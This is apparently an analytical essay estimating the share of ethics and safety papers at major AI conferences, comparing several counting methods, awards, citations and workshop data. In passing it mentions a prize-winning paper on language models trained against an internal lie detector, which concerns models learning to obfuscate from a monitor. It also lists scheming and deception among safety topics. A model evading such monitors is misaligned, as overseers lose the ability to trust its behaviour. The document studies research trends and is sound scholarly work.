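The fall at AAAI is large enough to need an explanation, but Stanford HAI doesn't offer one. If the percentages are right, AAAI went from roughly 330 responsible AI papers to about 255 in a year when its programme grew by a quarter. The counts by country in the same chapter changed just as abruptly, with papers from the United States falling from 788 to 394 and those from China rising from 322 to 812. Stanford HAI considers this consistent with China's lead in AI publishing generally. Two such abrupt changes in a single year could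 reflect a quick shift in researchers' interests, but it is worth checking whether the data or the method changed as well.

The AI Index classed only 67% of papers at FAccT and 55% at AIES as ethics in 2025, or about 61% for the two together. Since both are ethics conferences, these low shares give a rough idea of how much its method misses. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify papers from 2020 to 2025 at FAccT, AIES and EAAMO, a smaller ethics conference, and classed about 85% as ethics and another 4% as safety.

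If the AI Index also found only 61% of the relevant papers at the general conferences, and included no irrelevant ones, the true share there would be about 13% instead of 8%. This is probably too high, because the method seems to miss papers on subjects such as governance and participation, which Silva and Oduro found that machine learning conferences rarely publish. Some of the papers counted are probably also irrelevant, which would lower the true share.

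### Ethics and safety from 2020 to 2025

In their own count, Silva and Oduro separate ethics from AI safety. The count covers 69,290 papers from the three ethics conferences and seven general ones: NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, and the language-processing conferences ACL, EMNLP and NAACL.

| | All ten conferences, 2020 | All ten conferences, 2025 | Seven general conferences, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
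| Ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) | 836 (4.2%) |
| Safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) | 1,255 (6.4%) |
| Ethics and safety together | 352 (5.1%) | 2,495 (12.4%) | 2,091 (10.6%) |

The number of ethics papers almost quadrupled in five years, but the total number of papers nearly tripled, so ethics papers' share rose by only about a third. Silva and Oduro describe this share as a steady 5 to 7% a year, rounding up the 4.6% of 2020.

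They don't give a separate figure for the general conferences in 2020, but it can be estimated from their other numbers. FAccT and AIES had 138 papers that year, and EAAMO did not take place. If about 85% of those were about ethics, as in the whole period, then around 200 of the year's 318 ethics papers were at general conferences, where they made up 3% of all papers. By the same reasoning, the share averaged a little over 4% from 2021 to 2024, and it was 4.2% in 2025. There seems to have been a real increase early in the decade, but it didn't continue.

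The number of safety papers grew differently, from 34 in 2020 to only 160 (1.5%) in 2023. It then rose to 580 (4.0%) in 2024 and more than doubled in 2025. That year safety papers overtook ethics papers, narrowly across the ten conferences combined and by a wide margin at the general ones.

Ethics papers became more numerous throughout, so the counts don't support the idea that safety pushed ethics out of the main tracks. Silva and Oduro conclude that ethics grew slowly while safety grew quickly at the same conferences. The counts can't show whether some researchers who would have written about fairness chose safety instead. Finding out would require following individual authors over time.

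Some of the shift may also reflect changes in wording. Under Silva and Oduro's rules, a paper on social bias in language models counts as ethics unless it treats bias mainly as a safety problem, for example as part of a test of whether a model is harmless. Two teams could run similar experiments on offensive output and have their papers classified differently because of how they wrote their abstracts. As "safety" became the more common term, this would have moved papers from ethics to safety without any change in what people were studying. The effect on the overall trend is probably small, since Silva and Oduro put only 91 papers in a group of safety evaluations whose definition includes biased and unfair outputs, compared with 4,226 in ethics.

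Most of the ethics papers are on a few subjects. Fairness and discrimination account for 42% of them, and privacy and surveillance for 23%. Across six years and ten conferences, 58 papers were on labour and data work and 33 on environmental and societal impact. The replacement of human workers, the first public concern that Prates and colleagues listed, is still almost absent.

Normative and philosophical foundations were the subject of 313 papers, less than half a percent of the total, even with the ethics conferences included. If "ethics" means arguments about right and wrong, the main tracks still contain very little of it today.

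### Why one count gives 8% and another 4%

The AI Index's 8% and Silva and Oduro's 4.2% are both shares of papers at general conferences in 2025. Most of the difference seems to come from what the AI Index includes under security and safety.

Of the 1,521 papers in the AI Index's count, 641 are in that group. The other 880 are only in the groups for privacy, fairness and transparency. Because a paper can be in several groups, as many as 1,115 could be on at least one of these three subjects. About 270 of the 1,521 papers are from FAccT and AIES. If nearly all of those are on privacy, fairness or transparency, between about 610 and 850 such papers remain at AAAI, ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS. That is about 4% to 5.5% of all the papers these four conferences accepted, which is in line with Silva and Oduro's figure.

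The two figures measure slightly different things. The AI Index includes much research on how models reach their outputs, which Silva and Oduro mostly class as safety or reliability. It also leaves out the language processing conferences. Errors in opposite directions could have made the two figures closer than they should be.

Adding safety back in doesn't produce the AI Index's figure either. Ethics and safety together make up 10.6% of papers at the general conferences in Silva and Oduro's count, well above 8%. Their yearly figures for safety suggest why:

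| Year | Security and safety (Stanford HAI) | Safety (Silva and Oduro) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 276 | 160 |
| 2024 | 521 | 580 |
| 2025 | 641 | 1,282 |

The surge in 2024 is more credible because both counts show it and the teams used different methods. The AI Index's count starts higher because its keywords also match older kinds of research, such as protecting image classifiers from tampering. The two counts diverge in 2025. The AI Index's published keywords don't include "alignment", so its count may have missed a good part of the new work on language models.

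Roytburg and Miller found a lower share in a third count. They searched 102,329 papers from 2020 to 2025 and kept 6,442 (6.3%) as about ethics or safety. Of these, 2,959 matched only their ethics keywords, 2,874 only their safety keywords, and 609 both. Ethics papers, including those that matched both sets, make up 3.5% of the total, compared with 6.1% in Silva and Oduro's count for the same six years.

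Part of the explanation is the larger set of papers. More than half of Roytburg and Miller's collection is from language processing, including *Findings*, a series for papers that reviewers consider worth publishing but that aren't accepted to the main conference. They also included system demonstrations, tutorials and those workshop papers that appear in official proceedings, so their count isn't strictly main-track. The collection also lacks the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of that year's three largest conferences, and safety papers were most numerous in 2025.

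Even so, they found about as many safety papers as ethics papers over the whole period, whereas Silva and Oduro found about half as many. Under the broader definition, safety may well have caught up with ethics before 2025. The rapid growth of safety research is well established, but the year it overtook ethics depends on the definition used.

### If safety counts as ethics

The share depends more on whether safety is included than on any other choice. At Silva and Oduro's ten conferences, it rose from 4.6% to 6.0% between 2020 and 2025 with safety excluded, and from 5.1% to 12.4% with safety included. Safety accounts for about four fifths of the larger increase.

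There is a good case for counting safety research as ethics, since people do it to prevent harm. A paper on stopping a model from helping someone build a weapon is surely about a moral concern. Prates and colleagues would probably have agreed in part, because they thought AI researchers owed the public guarantees of safety, and their word list included "security" and "fooling".

The case is weaker for much of the research that goes by the name. Three subjects make up 72% of Silva and Oduro's safety papers:

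- interpretability (761 papers)
- red-teaming, or attacking a model to find out how it can be made to misbehave (422)
- alignment training (398)

Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, are mainly about scheming and deception, biological risks, tests for dangerous capabilities, or controlling untrustworthy models. People most often give these dangers as the reason for safety research.

Silva and Oduro also checked whether each abstract mentions harm to people or social groups, even in one sentence. About 78% of ethics abstracts do, but only 11% of safety abstracts. A mention of catastrophic risk alone doesn't count, so a safety paper about preventing a pandemic could fail this test. But 37% of safety abstracts describe no harm of any kind, and only 2% of the safety abstracts on interpretability mention harm to people. Many of these papers could be mistaken for basic research on neural networks.

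Adding only the 246 safety papers that pass the test would raise the six-year total of ethics papers from 4,226 to 4,472, or from 6.1% to 6.5% of all papers. That is too strict, for the reason just given, while adding every safety paper is too generous. A fair figure for 2025 is between 6% and 12% at the ten conferences, and between 4% and 11% at the general ones. To narrow these ranges, someone would have to judge the purpose of each safety paper.

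The narrower figure is the better test of the 2018 claim. Prates and colleagues were worried about subjects such as lost jobs and lost privacy, and most of the rapid growth since 2023 has been in other subjects.

### What can be compared over time

Comparisons within a single series are fairly safe. The word search used the same 28 words throughout, so its figures for 1995 and 2015 are roughly comparable. But a fixed list misses changes in vocabulary, so the search probably underestimates growth after 2015, when more researchers were writing about "fairness" and "bias". Silva and Oduro used the same models and instructions for every year from 2020 to 2025. If the models made mistakes at about the same rate each year, the trend is more reliable than any single percentage.

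In the word search, fewer than one in a hundred titles from 2017 match, while the AI Index puts the share of responsible AI papers at around 8% from 2019. Joining the two series would show a roughly tenfold increase in two years. Almost all of that increase must come from the change in definition and method, because the share hardly changes within the newer series.

The gap between the series includes 2018, when FAccT and AIES both started and fairness was becoming an established research topic. The share of ethics papers at the general conferences may have risen considerably between 2016 and 2020. The classifier's figure for 2017 is 2% and the estimate for 2020 is 3%, but the conferences and definitions differ too much for this to count as evidence of even a modest rise.

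It should be possible to close this gap. The old and new AI Index series both include 2019, so Stanford HAI could use that year to calculate how many papers the new method finds for each match with the old words. Applying one method to the whole period would be better. Prates and colleagues had abstracts for AAAI from 1984 and for NIPS from 2007, and a language model could sort them by the same rules that Silva and Oduro used for recent papers. People would also need to label a random sample from each decade, since the model might misread older abstracts, as the classifier seems to have done with older titles.

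None of the counts covers 2026 yet. Silva and Oduro collected papers from that year but left them out because several conferences had not published their proceedings. The current AI Index came out on 13 April 2026, according to AIhub's *2026 AI Index Report Released* (2026), and its figures end with 2025. The Index is annual, so its first figures for 2026 should appear in spring 2027. They will show whether the share of responsible AI papers, which has fallen since 2023, has continued to fall.

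## What it means for a topic to be marginal

Someone who calls ethics marginal in AI research, on the strength of its 4% of papers at general conferences, could mean any of four things:

- share: few of the papers at a conference are about ethics
- relative share: ethics has fewer papers than other topics of the same kind
- standing: ethics papers rarely win awards, attract citations or get the longer talks
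- influence: researchers on other topics write their papers as if ethics had nothing to do with them

A topic can be marginal in one of these ways and central in another. Relatively few machine learning researchers design optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a neural network's internal numbers during training, but everyone who trains a network uses one. Optimisers also have standing. *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers* (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026) lists three awards, one of them for a paper on a step in Muon, which it calls one of the most popular optimisers. By contrast, if a conference makes every author add a sentence about social impact, ethics will turn up in every paper, even if nobody there studies it.

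The 2018 study measured share and relative share. It had no data on standing, and a search of titles can't detect influence.

### Compared with other topics

Prates and colleagues used two sets of technical words as a baseline, a "classical" set of 23 terms, including "learning", "logic" and "vision", and a "trending" set of 20, including "neural network". Both sets appeared far more often than the ethics words at the AI conferences, and the trending words led by even more at the robotics conferences. The trending words peaked in the late 1980s, during an earlier wave of work on neural networks, and climbed again from the early 2010s. Ethics words showed no substantial rise to match, and Prates and colleagues called the picture "possibly troubling".

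The size of the gap means very little. "Learning" is in the name of two of the field's main conferences and matches papers on hundreds of unrelated problems, while "accountability" and "unemployment" each refer to one narrow concern. The technical words would also naturally match more titles because the study chose them partly from the words that appeared most often in those titles, whereas it took the ethics words from published accounts of public concerns.

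The counting rule widens the gap because it adds up every listed term in a title. "A Neural Network for Robot Navigation" would score three on the trending list (for "neural", "neural network" and "navigation") and one on the classical list. The only phrase on the ethics list is "machine bias", and neither of its words counts alone.

Differences in how broad the words are matter less in the comparison over time, since a word's breadth stays roughly constant from year to year. But the researchers chose the trending words in about 2017, knowing which topics had taken off, so those words were bound to show a recent rise. Most technical specialities that existed in 2010 would also have looked flat by comparison.

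A fairer test would compare ethics with topics of similar breadth. Silva and Oduro sorted their ethics and safety papers into narrow subjects, and these are the largest, as shares of all the main-track papers in their count:

| Subject | Class | Papers | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Ethics | 949 | 1.4% |
| Fairness in who gets loans, jobs and the like | Ethics | 883 | 1.3% |
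| Interpretability | Safety | 761 | 1.1% |
| Social bias and demeaning portrayals | Ethics | 690 | 1.0% |
| Red-teaming | Safety | 422 | 0.6% |
| Alignment training | Safety | 398 | 0.6% |

Interpretability is clearly not a neglected subject in 2026, but privacy and one branch of fairness each had more papers over these six years. The table makes ethics look slightly larger by comparison than it is, because it includes the three ethics conferences, where safety papers are rare, and leaves out interpretability research on narrower models. Six-year totals also don't show how fast safety has grown since 2024. Even so, a share of about 1% seems normal for a healthy speciality at conferences this large.

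Ethics is much broader than any of these subjects, so it needs a broader comparison. ICML sorts its papers into eight top-level subject areas (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards*). The average area therefore holds 12.5% of the programme, about three times the share of ethics at the general conferences in 2025. If each area were divided into five specialities, the average speciality would hold 2.5%, and ethics would be larger than most.

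Whether ethics is marginal by relative share depends on whether it is treated as an area or a speciality. Silva and Oduro's definition is as broad as an area, running from the mathematics of privacy to regulation and the working conditions of people who label data. Ethics is small for an area, but its two biggest branches, fairness and privacy, are each at least as large as an ordinary speciality.

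### Awards and citations

Awards show what a conference most wants to hold up as an example. Three recent rounds honoured 16 main-track papers, counting runners-up and honourable mentions:

| Conference | Main-track papers honoured | On ethics | On safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| ICLR 2026 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| ICML 2026 | 7 | 0 | 1 |

The safety paper, "The Obfuscation Atlas", examines what happens when developers train a language model against a lie detector that reads the model's internal activity. Another paper ICML chose, on how much language models memorise, is relevant to privacy, but the committee praised it as theory.

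The absence of ethics papers among the 16 award winners is weak evidence that awards disfavor the topic. If awards were given regardless of topic and 4.2% of papers were about ethics, we would expect 0.7 ethics papers among the 16, and the chance of finding none would be 0.958 to the power of 16, or about 50%. It would take about 70 awards, more than four years' worth at this rate, to have a 95% chance of at least one ethics paper. For the same reason, the single safety paper doesn't show that safety has higher standing.

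How committees choose papers could still work against ethics. Kamath and colleagues started with 36 candidates, of which 17 had very high reviewer scores and 20 came from area chairs (one paper qualified both ways). If reviewers undervalue ethics papers, a list that starts from their scores will underrepresent those papers. ICML's chairs saw a related problem and drew their 53 candidates from all eight subject areas to allow for different standards in each. They then cut the list to 22, partly by asking whether a paper would interest people outside "a niche subcommunity". That criterion could hurt a specialised paper on fairness, or help one whose findings affect everyone who trains a model.

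Ethics did much better outside the main track. ICML has a separate track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting a new method. In 2026, both of the track's honours went to papers on social harm. The winner argues that methods for aligning language models with human values also give authorities a tool for censorship. The other argues that research on deepfakes neglects the victims of AI-generated sexual images made without their consent. Agarwal and colleagues report that the track's chairs valued both papers for raising "important but neglected issues".

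NeurIPS (2025) also gave a best paper award to "Artificial Hivemind", which presents a dataset of open-ended questions to language models and shows that different companies' models answer in strikingly similar ways. The committee praised the work for addressing "pressing societal challenges". It appears to be the only winner from the datasets and benchmarks track. These are only three papers, but they suggest that work on social questions can win top awards when the criteria allow for it.

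Citations are also mixed evidence of marginality. *Whose fairness?* (2026), a study of 692 papers on bias in AI, found a median of 9 citations per paper and a mean of 93.5, because a handful of papers are very widely cited while most are not. One of the three most cited, by Obermeyer and colleagues, showed that an algorithm used in American health care referred too few Black patients for extra help. It appeared in the journal *Science*, so its citations don't show that ethics has any standing in the main tracks.

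Skewed citations are common in research, and *Whose fairness?* compares papers on bias only with one another. Testing whether ethics papers have low standing would require matching them with papers on other subjects from the same conference and year, then comparing their median citations. The same matching would work for oral presentations, which would give a firmer answer than awards because there are far more of them.

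### How other papers are written

The best-known evidence on influence comes from Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*. They took the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and six researchers read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each. They did three things with every paper:

1. They rated how well it connected the research to a need in society, on a four-point scale from no mention to a rigorous justification.
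2. They rated how far it discussed possible harm, on a similar scale.
3. They went through it sentence by sentence, more than 3,500 sentences in all, and noted every quality that the authors presented as desirable, such as accuracy or speed.

Two people independently rated 40% of the papers. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.60 on the social need scale and 0.79 on the harm scale, which is good for judgements of this kind.

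Of the 100 papers, 68 mentioned no social need. Another 17 named one without explaining their connection to it, 11 gave some explanation, and 4 argued the case rigorously. Two papers mentioned possible harm, and only one of those discussed it. Performance appeared as a value in 96% of the papers, generalisation in 89%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. None mentioned justice or autonomy, although the team was looking for both.

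The omission of harm matters more in some of the 98 papers than in others. One paper in the sample describes a faster way to carry out a standard geometric operation on a list of numbers, and it is hard to say what harm it should have discussed. But Birhane and colleagues also found no mention of surveillance, deepfakes or misleading footage in the papers on identifying people in images, swapping faces and synthesising video, although other researchers had already studied all three problems.

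The sample consists of famous papers, chosen because they both reflect and shape what the field values, so the percentages don't describe the average paper. Part of the sample also dates from 2008 and 2009, when machine learning affected far fewer people. But these older papers can't explain the result, because if about half the sample is from 2018 and 2019, at most two of the roughly 50 recent papers mentioned harm.

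A paper about ethics would almost certainly have named a harm, so at most one or two of these 100 highly cited papers can have been about ethics. Avelar and colleagues used a classifier to estimate that roughly 2% of papers in 2017 were about ethics, and at that rate one would expect one among the sample's 50 recent papers. Ethics papers were therefore no rarer among the most cited papers than their small overall share would predict.

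NeurIPS began requiring a broader impact section in 2020, and *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers in Assessing, Articulating, and Addressing the Potential Negative Societal Impact of Their Work* (2024) lists ICML and ACL among the conferences that followed with similar rules. A recount of papers that mention harm would probably give a much higher figure today, but partly because authors are complying with these rules. The NeurIPS checklist, reproduced in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024), lets authors answer that their work has no societal impact if they explain why. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) cites a 2021 study by Nanayakkara and colleagues as evidence that impact statements are often vague or leave out negative consequences.

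*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a replication. It searched 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022 for ten values, using word lists tested on 1,032 hand-labelled sentences. Two of the ten values concern ethics, one covering fairness, bias and privacy and the other implications for society. In AI-related fields such as computer vision, the abstracts stressed performance, generality and novelty, much as the famous papers had.

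Jiang and colleagues also found that seven of the ten values became more common in AI abstracts over the decade. They don't say which seven, and eight of the ten have nothing to do with ethics, so the seven may not include any ethical values. Their method, a word list, is also open to dispute. Birhane and colleagues had tried automatic labelling and rejected it because it favoured values that are easy to spot and missed those that authors express indirectly. Jiang and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of between 0.71 and 0.88. Those scores are respectable for a word list, but the labels could still often be wrong for values that few abstracts mention.

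There is good evidence that ethics had almost no influence on how the most prominent papers were written up to 2019. Nobody seems to have done the same close reading of papers since then.

### Whether importance should set a topic's share

Prates and colleagues argue that AI conferences need more ethics research because AI has a growing place in society. In the simplest version of this argument, a topic's share of papers should match its importance. Whether that is right depends on how much good each extra paper does.

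Suppose that n papers on a topic of importance w do an amount of good w × g(n), where each new paper adds less than the one before. A community that wants the most good from a fixed number of papers should shift its effort between topics until one more paper would do equal good in each. In symbols, w × g′(n) should be the same for every topic. Three possible forms of g give three different rules for a topic that is twice as important as another:

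| Good done by n papers | Good added by one more paper | Papers the more important topic should get |
|---|---|---|
| w × √n | proportional to w / √n | 4 times as many |
| w × log n | w / n | 2 times as many |
| w × (1 − 1/n) | w / n² | 1.4 times as many |

A topic's share of papers is proportional to its importance only in the middle row. The more important topic gets more papers in every row, but this depends on the assumption that both topics respond to effort in the same way. A grave problem that research can't do much about may deserve fewer papers than a modest one that it can solve.

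The importance of AI's effects on society is therefore a reason to want more ethics research, but it doesn't set a target or show that 4% is too low. The case for more research is strongest in subjects that hardly anyone studies, such as labour and the environment, where the next paper is likely to add a lot by any of the three formulas. It is much weaker for another variation on a well-known fairness algorithm.

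The share of papers that are about ethics is also a separate question from how researchers should behave. *Disentangling the Components of Ethical Research in Machine Learning* (Ashurst, Barocas and colleagues, 2022) lists the field's research agenda as one subject of debate, alongside how researchers conduct, evaluate and publish their work. Someone can be content with the number of ethics papers and still object that a paper on face-swapping does not discuss how the method could be misused.

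### Leaving ethics to specialists

A defender of the main tracks could say that research works by division of labour. Most people who train neural networks know little optimisation theory and don't need to, because specialists supply optimisers that work. Similarly, a few hundred people could study fairness and privacy while everyone else applied their results. A share of 4% would then be no cause for concern, and might even be more than enough.

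Prates and colleagues would not have accepted this defence, since they wanted "both current and future researchers" to consider the ethical consequences of their own work. But they offer no argument against specialisation, and the defence is good as long as other researchers use what the specialists produce.

Researchers in other areas have much less reason to adopt work on ethics than to adopt a better optimiser. A better optimiser improves their results, and almost every prominent paper is judged on performance. A fairness constraint often lowers accuracy, and someone has to decide which groups it should protect. Some ethical questions also arise before there is any result to apply. For example, developers must decide whether to build a system that identifies people from photographs, and they have already decided by the time a specialist writes about it.

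The evidence suggests that AI researchers overlook ethics findings relevant to their own work. The face-recognition and video papers in Birhane and colleagues' sample left out harms that specialists had already described. Several papers between 2020 and 2025 found that filters for toxic language, and methods for training models to be harmless, can harm people from racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English. Safety researchers develop and test such methods, so they have an obvious use for this finding. Yet in Silva and Oduro's count, none of the 91 safety papers on evaluating harm and trustworthiness has race as a substantial topic, and only 8.8% of all safety papers use the vocabulary of ethics in their abstracts.

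Part of that separation comes from the study's definitions, which count most work on social bias as ethics. Abstracts are also a poor place to look for borrowed results. A team might test its filter on several dialects because of an ethics paper, but mention that paper only in its methods section. Companies might apply the research to their products without publishing anything about it.

To test directly whether ethics research influences other work, someone could choose a few of its results, such as private training methods, standard forms for documenting datasets, and tests for unequal error rates, then search the full text of papers on other subjects for uses of them. If many papers used them, the specialists would be doing their job, and the small share of ethics papers would matter much less.

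## How many ethics papers appear in workshops, and whether they move to the main track

In 2022, about four in five fairness papers at NeurIPS were in workshops. Ngo (2023), in *Technical AI Ethics*, a chapter of that year's AI Index, counted papers on several topics in both the workshops and the main track. This seems to support Prates and colleagues, who thought that ethics might have a place in workshops but had been missing from the main track. But Ngo also counted more main-track papers on fairness than on causal inference, a topic Ngo describes as moving out of the workshops. The share of a topic's papers in workshops is therefore a poor guide to how well the main track covers it.

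### Counts for four topics

Each cell below lists the workshop number first and the main-track number second. Causal inference is the study of what causes what, such as whether patients recovered because of a drug or something else.

| Year | Fairness and bias | Privacy | Causal inference | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 24 / 10 | 14 / 2 | 0 / 9 | 7 / 5 |
| 2018 | 109 / 16 | 72 / 7 | 23 / 16 | 10 / 7 |
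| 2019 | 78 / 36 | 75 / 13 | 58 / 20 | 0 / 6 |
| 2020 | 113 / 36 | 138 / 12 | 29 / 43 | 4 / 19 |
| 2021 | 118 / 50 | 113 / 15 | 23 / 53 | 23 / 18 |
| 2022 | 310 / 71 | 76 / 27 | 19 / 61 | 0 / 24 |

The series runs from 2015, when the four topics had only 11 papers in total, to 2022. Safety research has grown rapidly since then, so the balance may be different now.

Stanford HAI's *The 2022 AI Index* (2022) describes all four as hot topics in AI ethics. The label fits causal inference less well, since much of it is statistics with no moral subject. Fairness and privacy are better indicators of ethics work.

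Ngo counted a main-track paper if its title contained a keyword, and a workshop paper if the workshop's theme matched the topic, whatever the paper's title. *Technical AI Ethics* (Ngo and Sakhaee, 2022), the same chapter in the previous edition, gives the keywords for fairness as "fairness" and "bias". A paper called "Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" would therefore count at a fairness workshop but not in the main track.

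The mismatch is probably worse for privacy. Ngo and Sakhaee's privacy workshops include one on federated learning, which trains a shared model without gathering everyone's data in one place. Every paper at that workshop would count as a privacy paper, while a main-track paper on federated learning would count only if its title included "privacy".

Searching for "bias" causes the opposite error. "Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases in machines", listed as an outstanding paper in the NeurIPS (2022) fact sheet, would match the search. But an inductive bias is an assumption that helps a system generalise from examples, and it has nothing to do with prejudice. Ngo's account of the method includes no step for removing such papers.

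In Ngo's count for 2022, only 27 of the 98 main-track papers on fairness and privacy were about privacy, although privacy made up almost half of the ethics papers in Silva and Oduro's count for NeurIPS and ICML. Ngo's title search probably missed many papers on privacy, or included many on bias in the technical sense, or both.

### Fairness from 2018 to 2022

In 2018, 87% of the fairness papers were in workshops (109 of 125). By 2022 the figure was 81% (310 of 381), which looks like a small shift towards the main track. The years in between don't fit that reading. Here are the percentages for fairness and causal inference, using the yearly totals for the main track in *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025) and, for 2022, the nearly identical 2,671 in Paper Copilot's *neurips 2022 statistics*:

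| Year | Fairness: papers in workshops | Fairness: main-track share | Causal inference: papers in workshops | Causal inference: main-track share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87% | 1.6% | 59% | 1.6% |
| 2019 | 68% | 2.5% | 74% | 1.4% |
| 2020 | 76% | 1.9% | 40% | 2.3% |
| 2021 | 70% | 2.1% | 30% | 2.3% |
| 2022 | 81% | 2.7% | 24% | 2.3% |

The percentage of fairness papers in workshops goes up and down without a trend, but their share of the main track rose. The number of fairness papers there more than quadrupled in four years, from 16 to 71, while the main track grew to about 2.6 times its size. Some of the rise may come from papers on inductive bias and similar subjects, but fairness was clearly not excluded from the main track.

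Even in 2017, Ngo's two keywords found 10 main-track papers, compared with three matches for the 28 words of Prates and colleagues.

By 2022, fairness made up a slightly larger share of main-track papers than causal inference. But 81% of fairness papers were in workshops, compared with 24% of causal inference papers, because workshops had 310 papers on fairness and only 19 on causal inference. Someone who saw only these percentages would wrongly conclude that causal inference was better represented in the main track.

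### Whether fairness was concentrated in workshops

If a conference has four times as many workshop papers as main-track papers, the average topic will have about 80% of its papers in workshops. To find out whether fairness was unusual, we have to compare its share of all workshop papers with its share of all main-track papers. The concentration ratio, C, does this:

C = (fairness papers in workshops / all workshop papers) ÷ (fairness papers in the main track / all main-track papers)

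A C of 1 means that fairness papers are equally common in workshops and the main track, and a C of 3 means that they are three times as common in workshops. C would be infinite if fairness papers appeared only in workshops.

Three of the four numbers for 2022 are known. If T is the total number of workshop papers, then

C = (310 / T) ÷ (71 / 2,671) ≈ 11,660 / T

T is hard to find. The 2022 fact sheet and the fact sheet from NeurIPS (2025) give the number of workshops (62 and 63) but not the number of workshop papers. *A Guide to NeurIPS 2022* (2022), published just before the conference by the technology company Zeta Alpha, mentions "more than 700 workshop papers" at 63 workshops.

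The total of 700 workshop papers is best treated as a minimum, because it averages only 11 for each of the 63 workshops, which must be far too low. At that rate, the 310 fairness papers would have filled 28 workshops, but NeurIPS's official list, *Workshops*, has only a few on fairness or social responsibility.

The table shows C for several possible totals. The last column assumes the title search found only 45% of the main-track papers on fairness, the recall that Avelar and colleagues measured for the 2018 word list.

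| Total workshop papers | Average per workshop | C from the published counts | C if the title search found 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 11 | 16.7 | 7.5 |
| 2,000 | 32 | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| 3,000 | 48 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 5,000 | 79 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 11,660 | 185 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

On the published counts, C falls to 1 only if the average workshop had 185 papers, which the reviewing rules make very unlikely. NeurIPS (2022) told workshop organisers to plan for three reviews of each paper and no more than three papers per reviewer, so a workshop needed at least as many reviewers as submissions. At that size, the workshops would have needed more than 11,660 reviewers in total, compared with 10,406 for the conference itself, unless many people reviewed for several workshops.

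An average of 30 to 50 papers per workshop seems more realistic, and would put C between about 1.7 and 6. Other errors could move it in either direction. Some papers at fairness workshops were probably about something else, and fairness papers at other workshops weren't counted. Fairness was probably more common in the workshops than in the main track, but the data aren't good enough to say by how much.

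Adding privacy makes little difference. The two topics together have 386 workshop papers and 98 main-track papers, so 80% are in workshops. T would have to be about 10,500 for C to equal 1.

### How the choice of workshops affects the counts

A workshop count can change abruptly because one group of organisers proposed a workshop, didn't propose one, or had its proposal rejected, whereas a main-track count results from thousands of separate submissions. According to Ngo's figures, workshop papers on interpretability fell from 23 in 2021 to none in 2022, which Ngo suggests may be due to changes in workshop themes.

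Interpretability papers were still appearing in workshops. Trustworthy ML Resources' *NeurIPS 2022* lists a talk on the properties of explanations at a workshop on robots and other embodied AI, and a poster on explaining image classifiers at a workshop on attention. Neither workshop was about interpretability, so Ngo's method missed both papers.

The same caution applies to the jump in fairness papers from 118 to 310 in one year. Ngo takes it as a sign of growing interest, which is plausible, since main-track papers also rose from 50 to 71. But two or three additional workshops, or a broader definition of a fairness workshop, could explain most of the increase.

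Getting a workshop accepted at NeurIPS has also become harder. The conference accepted 63 of 106 proposals (59%) in 2022 (Sedghi, Lin and colleagues, 2022, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Workshops*), 58 of 167 in 2023 (Lin, Lourentzou and colleagues, 2023, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Workshops*), and 56 of 204 (27%) in 2024 (Salim, Han and colleagues, 2024, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Workshops*). The number of workshops stayed around 60 until 2025, even though the main track more than doubled between 2021 and 2025. The number of workshops rose only for 2026, to 102.

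Sedghi and colleagues expected many of the rejected workshops to go to other machine learning conferences. If a fairness workshop moved from NeurIPS to ICML, the NeurIPS count would fall even though the same people were presenting the same work.

### The incubation hypothesis

Ethics papers may appear in workshops because the subject is young. According to the incubation hypothesis, new topics start in workshops and move to the main track as they mature. If this is right, a low main-track share is temporary, and workshops help ethics move into the main track. Ngo writes that topics "often filter out of smaller workshops" once they catch on, and end up in the main track or at specialised conferences.

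Peng, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Strengthening Subcommunities*, explain how incubation might work. Large conferences give every reviewer the same form, and reviewers apply the standards of their own subjects, so new kinds of research tend to do badly. At a workshop, people who know the topic can choose the papers and work out what makes a good one. If they meet year after year, they become a community with its own standards. Peng and colleagues say fairness research and machine learning for healthcare both began this way.

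Their evidence is a handful of successes. A topic that faded after one workshop would not be on such a list, so the examples can't show how often incubation works. More of the examples led to new conferences than to the main track. For instance, the first NeurIPS workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency took place in 2014, and a series of such workshops led to FAccT. Peng and colleagues recommend that conferences set an explicit goal for workshops to "incubate and then integrate growing subfields", which suggests that integration doesn't already happen reliably.

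Causal inference looks like the clearest case of a topic moving from workshops to the main track. The total number of papers on it stayed between 72 and 80 from 2019 to 2022, while workshop papers fell from 58 to 19 and main-track papers rose from 20 to 61. Ngo describes causal papers as having "made their way from workshops into the main track".

There are several reasons to doubt that causal inference moved from workshops to the main track. It already had nine main-track papers in 2017, when the chart shows none in workshops. Its share of the main track rose once, in 2020, and then stayed at 2.3%, so after that the topic grew only as fast as the conference. Growth alone would also have produced much of the shift away from workshops. In 2018, the topic had 23 workshop papers and 16 main-track papers. If it had also had 23 workshop papers in 2022, and its main-track papers had grown at the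 same rate as the main track, to 42, the percentage in workshops would have fallen from 59% to 35% with no change in the topic's standing.

The fall in workshop papers on causal inference is also questionable. The official list for 2022 has three workshops with "causal" in their names, and 19 papers is very few for three workshops. A fourth, "Algorithmic Fairness through the Lens of Causality and Privacy", would fit three of Ngo's four topics. Some papers may have been left out of the count or sorted under another topic.

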